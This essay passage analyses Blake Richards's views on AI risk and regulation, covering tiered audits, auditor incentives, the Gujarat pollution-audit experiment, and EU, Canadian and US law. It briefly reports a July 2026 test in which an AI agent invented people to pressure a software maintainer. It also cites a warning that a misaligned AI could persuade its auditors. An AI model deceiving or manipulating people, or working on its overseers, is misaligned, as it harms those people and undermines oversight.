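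By Richards's own standard, losing call-centre jobs might even be good for people who moved on to more varied ones, since answering the same complaints all day is close to the specialised drudgery that he and Marx objected to. But Revelio Labs notes that in poorer countries call centres long gave people a dependable first step into office jobs, and a young person who can't get such a job has less chance of a varied career. On the podcast, Richards spoke about meaning and variety but said little about income, which is probably the first thing a dismissed worker would ask about.

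### Concentrated power and surveillance

Richards and colleagues say much less about the concentration of wealth and power. They include it in their closing list without saying who would gain, who would lose, or how. Near the start they mention "the inadequacy of our current economic paradigm" in a world with more AI, and later they briefly worry about monopolies. One of the four was a vice president at Google, a company that any fuller account would have to discuss. Nothing shows that this is why they left the subject vague, but the vagueness is noticeable in an essay that asks people to turn to concrete problems.

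The persuasion research describes one way power could concentrate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that influence might go to whoever can afford the best systems, such as governments and large companies. If everyone had access, it might instead go to the developers, who decide which positions their models argue for.

In their 2025 experiments, larger models were only slightly more persuasive. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training went with about 1.6 more points of persuasion. By choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn, the researchers raised a small free model's effect from about 6 points to 9, level with a version of GPT-4o. On this measure, a group with little money, whether a charity or a scammer, could compete with a giant company. Later training made more difference than size. Two versions of GPT-4o that were thought to be equally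 large differed by 3.5 points, and only OpenAI knows exactly what it changed. A company could therefore gain an advantage by keeping its methods secret. The experiments didn't measure wealth, which could concentrate even if every chatbot were equally persuasive.

The essay says that facial recognition can track individuals and limit basic freedoms, and it lists the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments among existing risks. A biased lending model does damage through its mistakes, as did the system that led police to arrest Robert Williams, but a government that wants to follow its critics benefits from an accurate system. Better engineering would therefore reduce the harm from mistakes but could make the harm from surveillance worse.

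### Dumb AI and capable agents

The list also includes poorly designed systems in critical roles, which is close to the fear Richards stressed most when he spoke alone. His standard example is the doomsday machine in *Dr. Strangelove*. In the essay, he and his colleagues point out that the machine is simple. Its makers have stored "a clearly defined set of circumstances" on a tape, and the bombs go off when those circumstances occur. Richards and colleagues thought a real disaster of this kind, perhaps with millions of deaths, was more likely to come from a flawed system than from a superintelligent one.

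However, the machine in the film works as its builders programmed it to. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Richards had defined intelligence as the ability to adhere to a norm, whatever it may be, and by that definition the machine adheres perfectly to its only norm. He would probably answer that having only one norm is what makes it dumb, since people have to balance many at once. But the world ends because people put the machine in charge of the bombs and left themselves no way to overrule it. A much cleverer machine with the same rule and the same authority would be no safer. The danger seems to depend more on how much control people hand over than on how intelligent the system is.

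Capable agents are harder to place on his list. In the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 tests, an agent invented several people to put pressure on a software maintainer. This manipulation was not hypothetical, but no human had misused the agent to cause it. It also had little in common with the doomsday machine, because the agent was improvising. The essay comes closest to this case when it supports research on unintended manipulation, in a passage about which research on extinction was worth keeping.

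The essay repeatedly divides risks by date, contrasting present, real problems with future, hypothetical ones, but Richards disagreed with people like Bengio about how severe the harm from misaligned systems would be. An agent that deceives people today is a present harm by the essay's standard, and also a small example of what the other side fears. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with misaligned goals could use persuasion on its auditors. The tools that Richards and his co-authors wanted for use against human scammers would then have to protect the auditors too.

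## What he wants AI regulation to do

Richards discussed AI regulation most fully on the Super Data Science Podcast in November 2023, for about five minutes. Krohn asked how to deal with harms such as privacy violations and disinformation without holding back innovation. Richards called this "a very difficult circle to square" and proposed borrowing from industries that already test risky products, such as finance and medicine.

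He was talking rather than drafting a law, so some of the edges are vague. But his answer amounts to four tiers, which get stricter as a product becomes more likely to hurt someone:

1. **Voluntary audits.** A company that releases a model to the public pays an independent agency to test it. In return it gets a mark to show customers, much as a borrower gets a rating from Moody's, the credit rating agency.
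2. **Liability for obvious negligence.** People can go to court when a company has been plainly careless.
3. **Required audits or firm liability where people could get hurt.** Either the government orders an audit, or a company that skipped one has to answer for the damage.
4. **Strict government control of lethal uses.** The model here is drug approval, and some uses, such as an AI that decides by itself to fire a weapon, are off the table.

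Richards wanted to try voluntary audits first because he thought compulsory ones might "really start to impair the nascent AI economy". Krohn added "Like Europe", and Richards agreed. Both men also credited Europe with being tougher where lives are at risk, and Richards said heavy regulation of lethal uses would be in line with what Europe was doing. That gave Europe too much credit on weapons, since the EU's AI Act, then still a draft, exempts purely military systems.

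### Four products

Richards said an auditor should rule out, for example, a model that leaks private data or one that might "tell your child to kill themselves". But the audit is voluntary, and he said it's fine if a model "not doing anything too sensitive" goes wrong without one. He also said governments need a heavier hand whenever lives are at stake. So the same chatbot belongs in the loosest tier when it drafts an email and in a much stricter one when it talks to a desperate teenager, and the company can't know in advance which kind of conversation will happen.

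The gap is bigger for a mortgage-scoring model. In September, Richards had used biased mortgage decisions as his example of a warning that politicians should remember. Two months later he didn't mention lending, and because a refused loan doesn't physically injure anyone, the audit would seem to be voluntary. Perhaps he would count lending as "sensitive", a word he left undefined. If not, the applicant has to show obvious negligence, and this kind is rarely obvious because she sees only her own refusal, while the pattern shows up only across hundreds of decisions. A safety mark doesn't help her much either, since the bank chooses the model.

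Richards could close the gap by sorting products by how badly they can damage someone's life, physically or otherwise. But that would bring him close to the European approach, in which lawmakers list high-risk uses, including loan assessment.

Richards's own example is the self-driving car, which he says needs either required audits or liability for companies that skip them. Unlike an audit, a lawsuit comes only after a crash, and a rich company might decide that it can afford the lawsuits. California was already using permits. In October 2023, two weeks before the podcast came out, the state suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. A permit lets the state take cars off the road at once, which neither of Richards's options does on its own.

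He wanted AI in armed drones only to "supplement human decision making", though he doubted that this limit would hold. He worried partly about accidents, such as an autonomous fighter jet making a decision that starts a war. The rule would need much more detail, because a soldier with two seconds to approve a target the software has picked is technically still making the decision.

The comparison with medicine also fails here, because the US Food and Drug Administration can reject a company's drug, but an army belongs to the government that would be doing the approving. Outside limits would have to come from a treaty, the courts or the supplier. In a 2026 interview with the writer Yascha Mounk, Dean Ball, who worked in the Trump administration, described how one supplier tried to set limits. Anthropic's 2024 contract with the Department of Defense restricted the use of its model Claude in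 autonomous lethal weapons. The two sides later fell out over such limits, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a US appeals court upheld that designation, although a court in California had found a parallel one unconstitutional.

### What he and his co-authors resist

In the Noema essay, Richards and his colleagues wrote more about rules they disliked than rules they wanted. They didn't want governments to control advanced AI research as tightly as nuclear weapons research, and they suspected that most AI researchers didn't either. They also doubted two milder measures.

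One was limits on the open release of models and training data. They granted that such limits make sense for stopping an autonomous AI from spreading beyond human control, but feared the limits would hinder transparency and help monopolies. The concern about transparency has some merit, since Tripathy and Buckmann could look inside Gemma 3 for hidden racial bias because Google lets people download the model. However, open release also weakens Richards's own scheme. Once thousands of people can copy a model and remove its safeguards, it is hard to say who should pay to audit the altered versions, or whom a victim should sue.

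The other was a requirement that researchers fill in questionnaires about how their work might add to existential risk. The authors thought this might distract researchers from asking whether their results are reproducible or their models biased. It might, but the objection is weak because the same questionnaires could also cover reproducibility and bias.

The essay supports regulation "to prevent inappropriate deployment of AI" and to promote transparency in its development. It doesn't define "inappropriate", but a biased mortgage model would surely qualify, so the essay covers Richards's example better than the podcast does. A transparency rule would also go beyond a Moody's-style rating, which customers can see without learning how the company built the product.

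In September, Richards, Lajoie and Sridhar suggested three demands that the ethics and safety camps could jointly make of politicians: audits of AI systems, interpretable systems (ones whose workings people can understand), and a ban on developing lethal autonomous weapons. Sridhar thought weapons were a better subject for regulation than a pause on advanced models, because people better understand the risks and what to do about them.

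That list is stricter than what Richards said on his own in November. People who petition politicians to demand audits presumably want the audits to be compulsory, at least for some systems. The list also includes interpretability, which he didn't mention in November, and a ban on developing a weapon, which goes further than a rule against letting it fire by itself. He may have changed his mind, the list may have been a compromise among three people, or he may have meant something looser by "demand".

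### When the company pays the auditor

Richards acknowledged that "some people would critique" company-paid audits. He later said that nobody can get a medicine approved through an audit "that you happen to pay someone for". So he thought such audits were too weak for products that can kill, which leaves open whether they are good enough for other products.

Moody's was an unfortunate choice of example. Under the issuer-pays model, a company that sells bonds pays the agency that rates them, and it can hire another agency if it doesn't like the rating. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up to explain the crash of 2008, reported that 83% of the mortgage securities Moody's rated triple-A in 2006 were later downgraded. This doesn't prove the fees were to blame, because many people with no fee at stake also failed to foresee the fall in house prices.

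*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two studies that get closer to the cause. In one, a rating agency's internal surveillance team judged bundles of debt more accurately than its business-minded ratings team, and the gap between their judgments predicted later downgrades. The other compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by issuers and one by investors. Their ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake.

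Duflo and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on pollution. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat had required highly polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running, and a firm that filed false reports could lose its licence. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the pollution readings, which suggests that some auditors didn't take them.

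The researchers worked with the state regulator and included all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned half of the plants to a new system, which ran for two years and changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- The auditor received a flat fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
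- Engineers from an independent agency made unannounced visits to repeat some of the readings. Auditors knew that any reading had a 20% chance of a check.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended partly on how accurate they had been.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. The new system cut the rate of false passes by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully for the plants in the new one, so the change probably didn't come from hiring better auditors. Average pollution at those plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the plants that had been dirtiest.

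This is strong evidence that an auditor's incentives matter, and it considerably weakens the case for a plain version of the Moody's model. It is less clear which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers introduced them all together. The surprise visits may have mattered more than who paid the fee. The researchers also warn that the results might not carry over to other industries.

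A factory in Gujarat couldn't turn down its auditor, because the state could close a plant that filed no audit and cut off its water and electricity. Under a voluntary scheme, an AI company could stay out if it expected an honest auditor to fail its product. Not having a certificate might put customers off, but only if most of its rivals had one. Richards can keep his audits voluntary and still assign the auditors at random, but the companies that most need auditing would probably not take part.

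The other difference is that an engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare the reading with a legal limit, while there is no agreed way to measure whether a chatbot is safe for children. A mortgage model is much closer to the chimney, since a second auditor can feed it the same applications and count the approvals again, though hidden bias takes more work to find. The Gujarat reforms might therefore suit lending best, but Richards's scheme seems to make audits optional for lending.

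### The law in late 2026

The EU has passed compulsory rules of the kind Richards didn't want for ordinary products, but it has postponed many of them. Its AI Act sorts uses by risk. AI that assesses loan applications or screens CVs counts as high-risk, Euronews (2025) reported when the European Commission proposed the delay. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary of the amending regulation by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as a mortgage model, and August 2028 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law.

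One reason for the delay is that nobody had finished the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a guide updated in October 2026, says that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published their first such standard only in October 2026. That standard covers how a company manages quality, and the rest are still in development. Richards's voluntary auditors would have had the same problem, since they would also need standards to audit against.

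The amendments also help with bias. Cuatrecasas explain that developers and users of AI may now process sensitive personal data, such as race, when strictly necessary to find and correct bias. Without such data, a bank may struggle to tell whether its model treats Black applicants worse.

Other parts of the Act are already in force. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models, the kind that power chatbots. Clancy (2026), in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*, noted that banks also have to tell customers when they are dealing with a chatbot. Since 2 December, the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual deepfakes of people without their consent.

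Canada, where Richards works, has less in place. Its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister suspended Parliament. In 2023, the sociologist Mike Zajko argued in the magazine Policy Options that the bill would miss many present harms. It covered only "high-impact" systems without defining the term, and it left out the government's use of AI in areas such as immigration and policing.

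In June 2026 the Canadian government introduced two narrower bills. One would require companies behind chatbots to act responsibly, which would take chatbots out of Richards's voluntary tier. Ridder (2026) reports in *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation* that two safety advocates called it a good first step. The other is a privacy bill that would give people rights against automated decisions and allow fines of up to $25 million or 5% of a company's global revenue. It isn't expected to take effect until about 2030, according to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), so a Canadian denied a mortgage by a biased model may wait years for those rights.

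American states have regulated AI separately. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk in 2024 but signed a milder one in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Two weeks later he signed a law that requires operators of companion chatbots to adopt procedures for users who talk about suicide.

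Richards wanted governments to regulate armed drones more than any other product, but international law has been slow to cover them. Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva in 2014, and in December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for more talks.

### Do the two kinds of rule compete?

Richards and colleagues worried that rules about superintelligence would crowd out rules about present harms, but they acknowledged that some rules could address both. Their example was keeping autonomous AI out of the chain of command for nuclear weapons.

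The AI Act goes much further than that example. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted uses by risk. The Council and the Parliament later added the chapter on general-purpose models, and the final law still covers loan assessment. The code of practice for that chapter calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess the risks of losing control of them and of harmful manipulation, which Richards and his co-authors put at the top of their own list. California passed its laws on catastrophic risk and on suicidal chatbot users in the same session. These cases suggest that legislators can consider more than one kind of AI risk at once, though nobody knows what they would have passed if extinction had never come up.

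Fear of extinction doesn't seem to be why the EU is already enforcing its rules for powerful models while the mortgage applicant has to wait until December 2027, though someone who shares Richards's worry could point to that gap. The standards were late, the Commission wanted to simplify the rules for business, and banks welcomed the extra time. Similarly, in Canada, the host of the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026) sat on the government's AI strategy task force and recalled that only four of its 30 members focused on safety, while everyone else was there to talk about growth. The concern competing for politicians' attention there was that regulation would slow the industry down, and Richards wanted to keep most audits voluntary for the same reason.
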